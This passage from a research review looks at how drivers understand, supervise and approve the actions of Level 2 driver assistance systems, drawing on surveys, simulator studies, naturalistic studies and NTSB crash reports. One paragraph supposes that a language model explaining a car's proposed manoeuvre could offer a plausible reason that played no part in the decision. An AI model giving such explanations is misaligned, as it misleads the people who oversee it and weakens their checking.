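The test-track drivers had heard about the system's limits shortly before they set off. Owners may have read the manual years ago or never. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving:

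| System | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 53% | Not required for long periods |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | Required |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 12% | Required |

Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting with the system on than when driving unassisted. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which happens when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some of them had confused this lockout, the car's main penalty for inattention, with a temporary suspension.

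Owners can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is. Some may know that they are supposed to watch the road but decide that the risk is small. Owners who believe the car is self-driving need better information, but more information may do little for those who knowingly accept the risk.

IIHS thinks that design and marketing contributed to the differences between the systems. It points to the name Autopilot and to Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. But the owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. The journal version, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), warns that the results may not generalise because of these demographic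 differences.

In a later IIHS survey, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues asked 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles factual questions about their cars (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024; journal version 2025). The owners watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping to steer during this manoeuvre, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped helping.

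Most owners in all four groups thought that their system kept helping. This was true of the Ford and Nissan systems but not the Tesla and General Motors ones, so the Ford and Nissan owners' correct answers are weak evidence that they understood their cars.

Many owners of cars that required hands on the wheel thought they could take their hands off for long periods, while some owners of hands-free systems thought they could not.

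These owners may be better informed than most. To enter the survey, they had to find the set speed, the symbol for a detected vehicle ahead and the symbol for steering assistance in a picture of a dashboard. The task was meant to screen out people who didn't own such a car, and 1,491 people passed it while the same number failed. Some of those who failed probably weren't owners, but others may have been owners who couldn't read their own display. A driver who can't find the symbol for a detected vehicle will struggle to understand a prompt based on it.

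### Confidence and knowledge

Owners are also poor judges of how much they know. For *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, surveyed 3,466 drivers about lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. People who had bought their car new rated their understanding of both systems higher than people who had bought used rated theirs. But the two groups did equally well on a test of their knowledge, which was moderate but incomplete.

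Streetsblog's *Study Most Drivers Can't Differentiate AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reports on an older survey by the market research firm J.D. Power that supports the same conclusion. In the survey, 37% of drivers understood what an autonomous car can and cannot do, and those who claimed to know "a great deal" were less likely to do well on the test.

The AAA sample came from an online crowdsourcing site, so its percentages may not apply to all drivers. This matters less for the gap between confidence and knowledge, because the researchers measured both in the same people. The foundation has begun another survey that will run until mid-2027. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), the survey could become annual, which would show whether owners' knowledge keeps up as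 the systems change.

In a July 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, according to The Straits Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*. The results are expert opinions and don't measure what drivers know.

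A survey can reveal a false belief if the researchers compare the answers with how the car really works, but it is much less useful for predicting what someone will do in the few seconds after a prompt. The test-track drivers had just learned that objects in the lane were their responsibility, and most would presumably have said so in a questionnaire, but more than a quarter still hit one.

What people say they would do has the same weakness. Mueller and colleagues showed owners a video of a pickup truck whose trailer was swinging in and out of the next lane. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were more likely to say they would move to the side of their own lane and keep their hands on the wheel. Unlike a real driver, they had 29 seconds of video and a question telling them steering was an option.

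Pausing a simulation to ask drivers what the car will do next is a better test for confirmation prompts. If the mirror showed a motorcycle and the drivers then answered the prompt, researchers could also see whether their predictions explained their decisions.

### Feeling in control

Drivers' sense of control can be as misleading as their confidence. Some evidence comes from the May 2026 study of meaningful human control by George and colleagues, in which a simulated car steered towards a motorcycle. Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and drove once by hand and eight times with automated steering, for under two minutes each time. The speed stayed at 50 km/h, and drivers could only steer.

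In four of the automated drives, the driver and the car steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel (*haptic shared control*). In the other four, the car stopped steering completely when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and resumed later (*traded control*). Drivers reacted faster to the car's mistake when they shared the steering. They also tended to report feeling more in control and understanding the car better, although the researchers treat these comparisons of ratings as exploratory.

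The researchers predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings but confirmed only one, between opposing steering forces and feeling less understood by the car. This result is strong enough (*p* = 0.001) to survive a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because 15 tests could easily produce one positive result by chance.

In another case, contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions need bigger corrections, which may make people more aware of their own influence. This result (*p* = 0.014) would not remain significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, a driver's feeling of control would be a bad guide to how well they can prevent a crash.

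The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, and it didn't adapt to anyone. Smooth steering was enough to make it seem responsive, so the drivers mistakenly felt that it understood them. A polite, well-timed confirmation prompt could similarly give drivers the impression that the car shares their view of the traffic when it has only checked its own sensors.

Drivers rated their own responsibility as high under both arrangements. The researchers had told them they were responsible, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel it, whether or not the system made it easy to step in. This supports the idea that asking for approval makes drivers feel responsible, but it also shows that they can feel responsible without having much real control.

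The drivers were more alert than owners are likely to be, because they knew that the system might fail to detect things and it failed on every automated drive. The researchers also point out that people may feel in control when they are not.

### Whether explanations help

George and colleagues recommend that cars communicate their intentions more clearly through the steering wheel, a display or sound, but they didn't compare cars that did so with cars that did not. Koo, Kwac and colleagues came closer to making this comparison in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), a simulator study of a car that braked automatically. Before the car braked, some drivers heard *how* it would act (e.g. "The car is braking"), some heard *why* (e.g. "Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

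Drivers who heard only how the car would act drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason for the action drove better, and this was the message drivers liked best. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about the experience, so a designer who followed drivers' preferences would have chosen a less safe message.

The reason may have helped because it gave drivers information about the road. "Obstacle ahead" gives them something to look for, while "The car is braking" only describes what they are about to feel anyway. For a lane change, "Slow lorry ahead" explains why the car would change lanes but not whether the next lane is free, so a driver could fully understand the reason and still approve a lane change into a motorcycle.

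Koo and colleagues studied a car that braked without asking, so their drivers had no proposal to refuse. An explanation could make people drive better after the car acts and still not help them catch its mistakes. It could even make them worse at it by increasing their trust. Suppose a car makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe, and a driver without explanations refuses half of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones:

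| | No explanation | Explanation that only raises trust | Explanation that helps checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals refused | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Safe proposals refused | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Approval rate | 94.6% | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Erroneous approvals | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The explanation that only raises trust would look like a success in a customer survey. Drivers would approve more proposals without getting better at telling safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones. They would turn down fewer good proposals, but they would also approve seven unsafe manoeuvres instead of five.

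The car could also indicate what information it lacks. A message such as "I cannot see past the van" would show drivers where their own check is most useful. But in the 2019 overtaking experiment at Ulm, all the drivers knew that the slow car was blocking the sensors, and three quarters still approved a manoeuvre into oncoming traffic. This result and the crashes of the trained drivers on the Swedish test track show that knowing about a limitation is not enough. Since every driver at Ulm had the information, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little.

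Explanations from language models, the software behind chatbots, raise the same problem and are more persuasive. A language model could describe the traffic and answer a driver's questions about a proposed lane change, but if it relies on the same sensor data as the rest of the car, its explanation will also omit a motorcycle that the sensors missed. The model might also give a plausible reason that played no part in the car's decision. Fluent explanations could easily discourage checking, as confident wording did in the network-diagnosis experiment.

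Drivers also need time to read or hear the explanation. A driver with six seconds to decide may spend three of them on it, and a longer explanation leaves less time to check the mirror.

Researchers could test whether explanations improve oversight by showing three groups of drivers the same safe and unsafe proposals. One group would get no explanation, one would get an accurate explanation, and one would get an explanation that is equally plausible but unrelated to the traffic. If accurate explanations help drivers check proposals, drivers who get them should refuse more of the unsafe ones than the other two groups. If both kinds of explanation raise approval by the same amount, drivers are responding to being given a reason, regardless of its content.

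## Observation of drivers on public roads

Simulator experiments last an hour or two, and nobody can get hurt in them. To study behaviour in real traffic over days or weeks, researchers run *naturalistic studies*, in which cameras fitted to a car film someone's ordinary trips. Two of these studies examined automated lane changes, and their results seem to conflict. In one, drivers looked towards the next lane less often when the car steered. In the other, they checked about as much as when they changed lanes by hand.

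Neither study included a confirmation prompt. Either the driver commanded the lane change or the car started it on its own. The results can show whether people keep checking once they no longer steer, which is necessary for informed approval, but not whether anyone would refuse an unsafe proposal.

### Two studies of automated lane changes

Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers*, coded where drivers looked during 2,473 motorway lane changes in Teslas. Drivers made some of these by hand and the others with Tesla's auto lane change, which steers into the next lane when the driver prompts it.

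Drivers glanced more at the adjacent lanes and over their shoulders before and during manual lane changes than automated ones. During automated lane changes, they looked more in the rear-view mirror. The difference was larger for moves into the leftmost lane, which is normally the overtaking lane on American motorways.

Some of this shift may be sensible, because the main danger in an overtaking lane is a fast car coming up from behind, and the rear-view mirror shows it well. But that mirror doesn't show a motorcycle already alongside.

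The pattern reversed at exits, where drivers made more preparatory glances to the adjacent lanes when the car was steering. This fits poorly with the simple idea that automation makes people careless. Perhaps drivers trusted the car less at exits, where a mistake is harder to undo.

For *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) lent 12 people in the Washington, D.C. area a car with General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise system for ten days each. The drivers looked in a mirror or over a shoulder for nearly every completed lane change, whether they or the car steered. The number and duration of these glances did not differ significantly between Super Cruise and manual lane changes, and drivers kept checking as they gained experience.

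| | Noonan and colleagues | Llaneras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Tesla auto lane change | Super Cruise |
| Lane changes | 2,473, manual and automated | 698 attempted by the system, plus manual ones for comparison |
| What started the automated ones | The driver's command | The car (510) or the driver's command (188) |
| Glances compared with manual driving | Fewer to the side, more to the rear-view mirror | No significant difference in number or duration |

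Drivers on real roads checked much more reliably than those in the simulator experiment by Muslim and colleagues, who gave nearly a third of their approvals without checking their mirrors. Real danger probably explains part of the difference. The Super Cruise drivers also had a duty to supervise, while the simulated car was at Level 3, which does not require constant supervision.

Neither abstract gives the size of the differences or names a funder. Gershon and two co-authors, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer, work at the AgeLab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Llaneras works at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, and according to his staff profile there, *Eddy Llaneras*, his current work largely supports carmakers and their suppliers. Automotive Fleet reported that he was also principal investigator for earlier research on driver attention that General Motors carried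 out partly on its own test track.

One of his co-authors, Y. Glaser, is probably the Yi Glaser whom LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues list as a General Motors employee in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*. If so, the more favourable result comes partly from the company that makes the system. That is a good reason to repeat the study independently, though it doesn't show that anyone miscounted the glances.

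### Why the results differ

The two studies may not contradict each other at all, because they seem to have counted different things. Noonan and colleagues separated glances by direction. Llaneras and colleagues report mirror checks and looks over the shoulder together, so a driver who swapped one kind of check for another would show no change. Some invented figures show how both results could come from the same drivers:

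| Glances per lane change | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| To the side mirror, the next lane or over the shoulder | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| To the rear-view mirror | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A researcher who compared only glance totals would find no difference. Comparing glances by direction would reveal a 30% drop in sideways glances, which made drivers more likely to miss the motorcycle.

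Results also depend on how a study codes looks over the shoulder. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study of people new to Tesla's Autopilot, classed them as *off-road* because some drivers had turned to talk to passengers or reach for something on the back seat. Llaneras and colleagues counted the same movement as a safety check.

The Super Cruise study was also small. If automation reduced check glances from 2.0 to 1.8 per lane change on average, and the reduction varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.4, a comparison of 12 drivers would find a significant difference only about one time in three. The study's 698 lane changes help less than they seem to, because they all came from those 12 people. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a modest decline. Noonan and colleagues had more lane changes, but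 probably not many more drivers. An earlier MIT analysis of the same feature, *Characterizing the use of Tesla’s Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022), used 5,154 lane changes by 19 people.

In that earlier analysis, drivers had Autopilot on for most of their motorway driving, yet they made more lane changes by hand than with the automated feature. The automated changes happened at higher speeds and with less braking and accelerating, which suggests that drivers used the feature only in a limited set of circumstances. If drivers command automated lane changes mainly when the road is quiet, they have less to look at, and lighter traffic may explain some of the drop in sideways glances. In the Super Cruise study, the car determined the timing of 510 of the 698 attempts, so drivers had less chance to use the automation only for easy lane changes.

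The timing of the glances may also differ. A driver who commands a lane change can check first and then signal. When the car starts the manoeuvre, the driver may look because the indicator has come on, and that look counts as a check even though it comes after the decision. The look would still help the driver stop a bad lane change, much as it would during a veto window.

Differences in driver monitoring could also have contributed. Super Cruise films the driver's face and reminds the driver to look at the road. Autopilot in the 2020 cars that Mueller and colleagues studied inferred attention only from turning force on the steering wheel, and the Teslas in the lane-change study probably did much the same. A camera that keeps drivers' eyes up would make them more likely to notice the traffic around them. But it is designed to get them to look ahead, so it wouldn't prompt them to check over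 their shoulders.

Length of use and awareness of being filmed are harder to assess. The Super Cruise drivers had ten days, while MIT usually lends its cars for a month. Ten days may be too short for people to form new habits or forget the cameras, and Llaneras and colleagues suggest longer studies. Drivers in both studies presumably knew researchers would watch the video, so awareness can explain the difference between the studies only if it wears off.

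The way the glances were grouped and the small number of drivers seem enough to explain the disagreement. Researchers could check this with little effort by recounting the glances in the Super Cruise video by direction. If sideways glances were as common in automated lane changes as in manual ones, the cars or the drivers would have to explain the disagreement.

Other MIT work supports the idea that Autopilot changes what drivers look at. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* is based on 290 times when drivers switched the system off. With Autopilot on, their glances away from the road lasted longer, and fewer of those glances had to do with driving.

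### Attention after weeks of use

Theory predicts that people check less once a system has proved reliable, but ten days may be too short to observe this decline. Several studies have followed drivers for a month or more, but they mostly measured general distraction rather than mirror checks before lane changes. Their findings are indirectly relevant to approval because a driver who is eating or holding a phone when a prompt appears has more to take in before deciding whether to approve the manoeuvre.

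For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), a joint project of IIHS and MIT, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues filmed 29 people around Boston as each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. They compared the first two weeks with the last two, measuring the time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

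| | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hours of driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 13.6 |
| Group A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 9.2 |
| Group B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 17.1 |
| Group C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as if they were monitoring something new. By the second fortnight, they were more distracted with it than without it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, and this hardly changed. Reagan and colleagues conclude that drivers reliably pay less attention with partial automation, either soon after they start using it or after a few weeks. The journal version, *Behavior change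 associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, reports the same patterns.

"Reliably" is a strong word for these data. The rise in group B rests on about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight. The drivers were distracted for about nine of those minutes, nearly all of them spent eating, grooming or doing similar things, so a single long meal could account for much of that time. The rise in group A fell just short of statistical significance. In the last two weeks, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but on this overall measure the difference was significant only in group B.

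Distraction also rose significantly during manual driving in groups A and C. Automation can't have directly caused that increase. The drivers may have got used to the car, or to the cameras.

Group C provided the most data, with nearly 26 hours of Pilot Assist over the four weeks, and its drivers were the most distracted. They also had the newest software, drove more than the others, and received training that stressed the system's benefits, while the training for groups A and B stressed its limitations. Any of these differences could explain the distraction, and the study's design doesn't separate their effects. The effect of training would be the easiest to test, because researchers could randomly assign the two versions to people with identical cars.

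Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) dealt with the problem of drivers relaxing for reasons unrelated to automation. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, they had people commute for six to eight weeks in one of five Level 2 models and required them to leave the automation off one day a week. That day gave a fairer comparison than ordinary manual driving does, because people tend to switch automation off when traffic gets difficult.

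The results were mostly reassuring. Drivers used the automation for more than 70% of their time on the interstate and showed no more fatigue or fidgeting than on the control days. The only secondary activity that increased with automation was listening to the radio. But the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went on, which Cooper and colleagues took as a sign that drivers were supervising in a more relaxed way.

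*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a report for the AAA Foundation, gives further results from the same project. Drivers did more things unrelated to driving as they grew used to the car, but the increase was no greater with automation than without. This suggests that growing familiarity with the car was responsible. However, habits learned with the automation on may also have carried over to the control day, when it was off, which would hide part of the automation's effect.

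The drivers also made test drives with a researcher on board before and after those weeks. On the first test drive, behavioural measures suggested that they paid more attention to the road with automation than when driving by hand. After six to eight weeks, attention with automation had fallen significantly on the easier of two stretches of motorway. Recordings of brain activity showed no such decline. In surveys, the drivers said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander but still monitored the car in case they had to take over.

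The decline on the easy stretch matters most for confirmation prompts, because a car is most likely to propose overtaking on an open, undemanding road. But this is only one of several results, and the brain recordings don't support it.

The Dutch study *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* followed new users who drove a Tesla or a BMW for one month without automation and then for two months in which they could use it as they liked. The direction of their heads showed no trend over the weeks. However, head position turned out to be too crude a measure to tell whether a driver was attentive, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence about where drivers were looking.

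Changes within a single drive may be easier to detect than changes over weeks. *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving* (Chouchane, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers returned their gaze from the mirrors to the road less often after 15 minutes of automation than after five.

The studies give fairly consistent evidence that drivers relax over several weeks, but much weaker evidence that automation is the cause. None of them followed drivers for as long as an owner keeps a car.

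### Learning what the car will accept

Like confirmation prompts, a car's attention reminders require the driver to respond, and the car accepts only certain responses. Research on these reminders therefore gives some idea of how people might adapt to a prompt they see several times a day.

Mueller and colleagues observed 14 people with no experience of partial automation during their first month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. When Autopilot sensed too little force on the steering wheel, it went through a sequence:

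1. A small icon, a flashing blue light and a text asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly, for up to about 15 seconds.
2. The icon turned red and a tone sounded.
3. Two more tones sounded.
4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and automated steering became unavailable for the rest of the drive.

The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, or about one every three miles. Of these reminders, 98% ended during the first step.

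| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first step, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Hands on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned to respond to reminders sooner, so fewer escalated. They also took their hands off the wheel more, looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. Mueller and colleagues describe this as discovering windows of opportunity, meaning that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated.

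The lockout figures are less informative than they look because only four drivers had any lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. For hands and eyes, the researchers coded video only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, and drivers may have behaved better during the rest of the trip. This doesn't affect the rate of reminders, which covers every mile driven with Autopilot on.

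Of the reminders that ended at the first step, 52% began while the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor measured turning force, so a hand resting lightly on the rim could go undetected. To the driver, these reminders were false alarms. Drivers stopped them by nudging the wheel, which some did with a knee, or by turning a scroll button, whether or not anything on the road needed attention.

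If a car requires only a button press to confirm a manoeuvre, drivers could learn to press the button without checking the road, and their quick responses would look like good cooperation in the data. A required glance in the mirror at least gives the driver some information, which a nudge of the wheel does not.

Mueller and colleagues conclude from the same results that stricter rules could teach people safer behaviour, since they learned the system's existing rules within weeks. The drop in escalated reminders supports this, at least for the behaviour that the car measured and penalised. But the time drivers spent with their hands off the wheel increased, even though the reminders were meant to keep their hands on it.

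Reminders are also common in cars that monitor the driver's face. LeBlanc and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, collected ten months of data from 5,829 customers' cars with Super Cruise. The car reminded the driver to pay attention at least once in 49% of the periods of use. In 90% of cases the driver responded before the car signalled them to take over. The study avoids the problem that people may behave differently in a borrowed car, but it has no video showing what drivers were doing when the reminder came.

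### Why unsafe lane changes escape observation

Researchers can't ethically plant an unsafe proposal in real traffic, as they can in a simulator, so they have to wait for the car to make a mistake. If one lane change in 1,000 were unsafe, there would be about an even chance that none of the 698 attempts in the Super Cruise study was unsafe. At one in 10,000, that chance would be 93%, and even the 2,473 Tesla lane changes would probably not include an unsafe one.

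If one in 10,000 proposals is unsafe, estimating how often drivers refuse the unsafe ones takes about 620,000 proposals. A carmaker's fleet could supply that many. Drivers in the Super Cruise study experienced about four automatic lane changes a day, and in LeBlanc and colleagues' fleet, 72% of the cars used the system at least once. If the cars that used it asked for approval as often as the study cars changed lanes automatically, they would produce enough proposals in about five weeks.

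It is difficult to identify which proposed manoeuvres were unsafe. If the driver refuses a lane change, nobody finds out whether it would have ended badly. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, it is also missing from the car's records. Researchers would need separate outward-facing cameras and people to review the recordings, which a fleet of customers' cars doesn't normally provide.

Safe outcomes are hard to interpret. LeBlanc and colleagues found no automatic collision notifications in 2.8 million miles with Super Cruise on. Even if that count is complete, it is consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 940,000 miles. The result could also be due to attentive drivers, good software or easy conditions. Owners were about twice as likely to use the system in free-flowing traffic as in half-congested traffic, and they changed lanes 54% to 75% less often with it on.

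A recorded mirror check doesn't show what the driver understood, as the test-track crashes in Sweden demonstrated. Researchers can't tell from road video whether the driver judged the speed of the car behind or knew whether their own car had detected it.

Observers could learn more by studying ordinary gaps than by waiting for dangerous ones. The gaps a car accepts range from generous to fairly tight, and sensors can record the difference. A driver who is really judging the traffic should cancel or refuse more often when the gap is tight, even if none of the lane changes is unsafe. If drivers refused just as rarely in tight gaps as in generous ones, their mirror checks would have little influence on what the car did.

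## Crash investigations and insurance data

Crash investigators start with a dangerous mistake a car has already made and work backwards through its records, whereas researchers who film ordinary driving may wait years to see one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes this way and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes that happened eight days apart. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Both cars were keeping to their lane, so neither crash tested a confirmation prompt, but both tested the driver supervision that such prompts depend on.

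### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| What the car hit | A stationary Honda | A stationary Hyundai, which it pushed into a Toyota |
| People killed | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stationary cars |
| Clear view of the hazard | About 12 seconds | At most about 5 seconds |
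| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the central screen, 1 on the road | 5 seconds on the road |
| The monitoring system's rating | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or swerving before impact | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station at 9:48 p.m. In the five seconds before he hit the Honda, he alternated between looking at the screen, for a total of 4.0 seconds, and at the road, for a total of 1.0 second. His longest look at the road lasted 0.4 seconds. He told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

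The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, which seems too high. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, after he had looked away for at least five seconds, so most of that time came before the 30-second period. The records support a minimum of about ten seconds.

The Philadelphia driver was on the motorway at 3:16 a.m., and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal standard for presuming impairment. Another car had just swerved round the stationary vehicles and may have blocked her view of them until late. An image from the monitoring camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with a dark rectangular object in her left hand, at the top of the steering wheel. The object was probably a phone, but investigators were unable to examine hers.

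By March 2026, prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and she was awaiting trial, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*.

### How both drivers passed as attentive

Ford's system alerted drivers after they looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so each of the San Antonio driver's last three looks gave him another five seconds before an alert. The UN rules also use 0.2 seconds as their minimum for visual re-engagement. A confirmation prompt that accepted a mirror glance of that length would be just as easy to satisfy.

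People can sometimes spot a hazard in a fraction of a second, but they miss more when they don't expect one. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people identified hazards in driving clips with 80% accuracy after viewing them for less than half a second. Half of those clips contained a hazard. In another experiment, where only 1% did, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver answering prompts from a reliable car is much closer to the second situation, so they will probably catch less with a short glance before approval than they would in a simulator full of planted errors.

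A different failure occurred in Philadelphia, where the monitoring camera sat on the steering column and could not detect anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held in that space. Each time, the system recorded him as looking at the road.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, has stricter criteria. It expects a warning after a driver looks away for three seconds, or for ten seconds in total within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks would have restarted it. It is less clear whether he would have got a warning in time, because there is no record of where he looked between the last alert and the final five seconds.

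### A hazard the car was not going to brake for

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving, in order to avoid sudden braking for road signs and bridges. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the separate emergency braking system to react to a stationary car at night and at such speeds either. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors detected the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence.

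The driver was therefore the only protection against these hazards. The owner's manual warned about limits at night but did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

This makes it hard to accept the NTSB's conclusion that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities played no part in either crash. The San Antonio driver had driven his car nearly 12,000 miles and could explain BlueCruise, but he could hardly have learned about the threshold from the manual. The NTSB writes elsewhere in the same document that it could not determine how much experience the other driver had.

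The finding that both drivers relied too heavily on the automation is a plausible inference, but people also look at navigation screens and drive drunk in ordinary cars. The best evidence for it is the behaviour itself, since few people driving by hand at 75 mph would spend four of five seconds looking at a screen. The published records contain too little about how the two drove without BlueCruise for a proper comparison. For the San Antonio driver, they show speed during some manual driving but not where he looked. For the Philadelphia driver, they contain three gaze readings from the ten seconds before she switched BlueCruise on, and in all three she was looking away from the road.

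On the Swedish test track, drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act. The San Antonio driver seems to have barely seen the one in his path. In both cases, drivers failed to supervise the car. Better driver monitoring might have got the San Antonio driver to look up, but the test-track drivers were already looking and needed a different remedy.

A confirmation prompt would have made no difference in either crash. The car prompts the driver before it starts a new manoeuvre, but here the danger came from continuing as before. The car also could not have proposed a way round an obstacle it had not recognised.

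### Recommendations after the crashes

The NTSB made six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require three things in new cars with Level 2 systems:

- driver monitoring that adds up short looks away from the road and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it
- records of when the automation was available and in use, what alerts it gave and what faults it had
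- automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash

It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same way, to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. BlueCruise drivers could switch emergency braking off, although neither of these two had. Finally, it asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including ways to keep drivers engaged.

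None of the six mentions asking drivers to approve manoeuvres. The guidelines could cover such requests, since the NTSB considers design that keeps drivers involved stronger than warning them. Its example is a car that shares the steering with the driver.

Ford replied that the inquiry had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford's point about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it and the NTSB objected to the design. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own inquiry, according to WardsAuto.

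### Earlier crashes with Tesla Autopilot and Uber

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Tesla's Autopilot. The first fatal crash with a Level 2 system that it investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Before a later crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

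Supervision can fail even when someone is paid to do it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The operator behind the wheel, whose only job was to watch the road and step in, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB blamed her distraction and Uber's poor oversight of its operators.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA, which has powers beyond making recommendations, opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a broad inquiry into crashes, human factors and how the car kept drivers engaged. After discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for every model with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA quotes Tesla's explanation that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

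Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks when drivers used automated steering away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising. Tesla tried to fix a supervision problem with stricter reminders, which drivers can adapt to.

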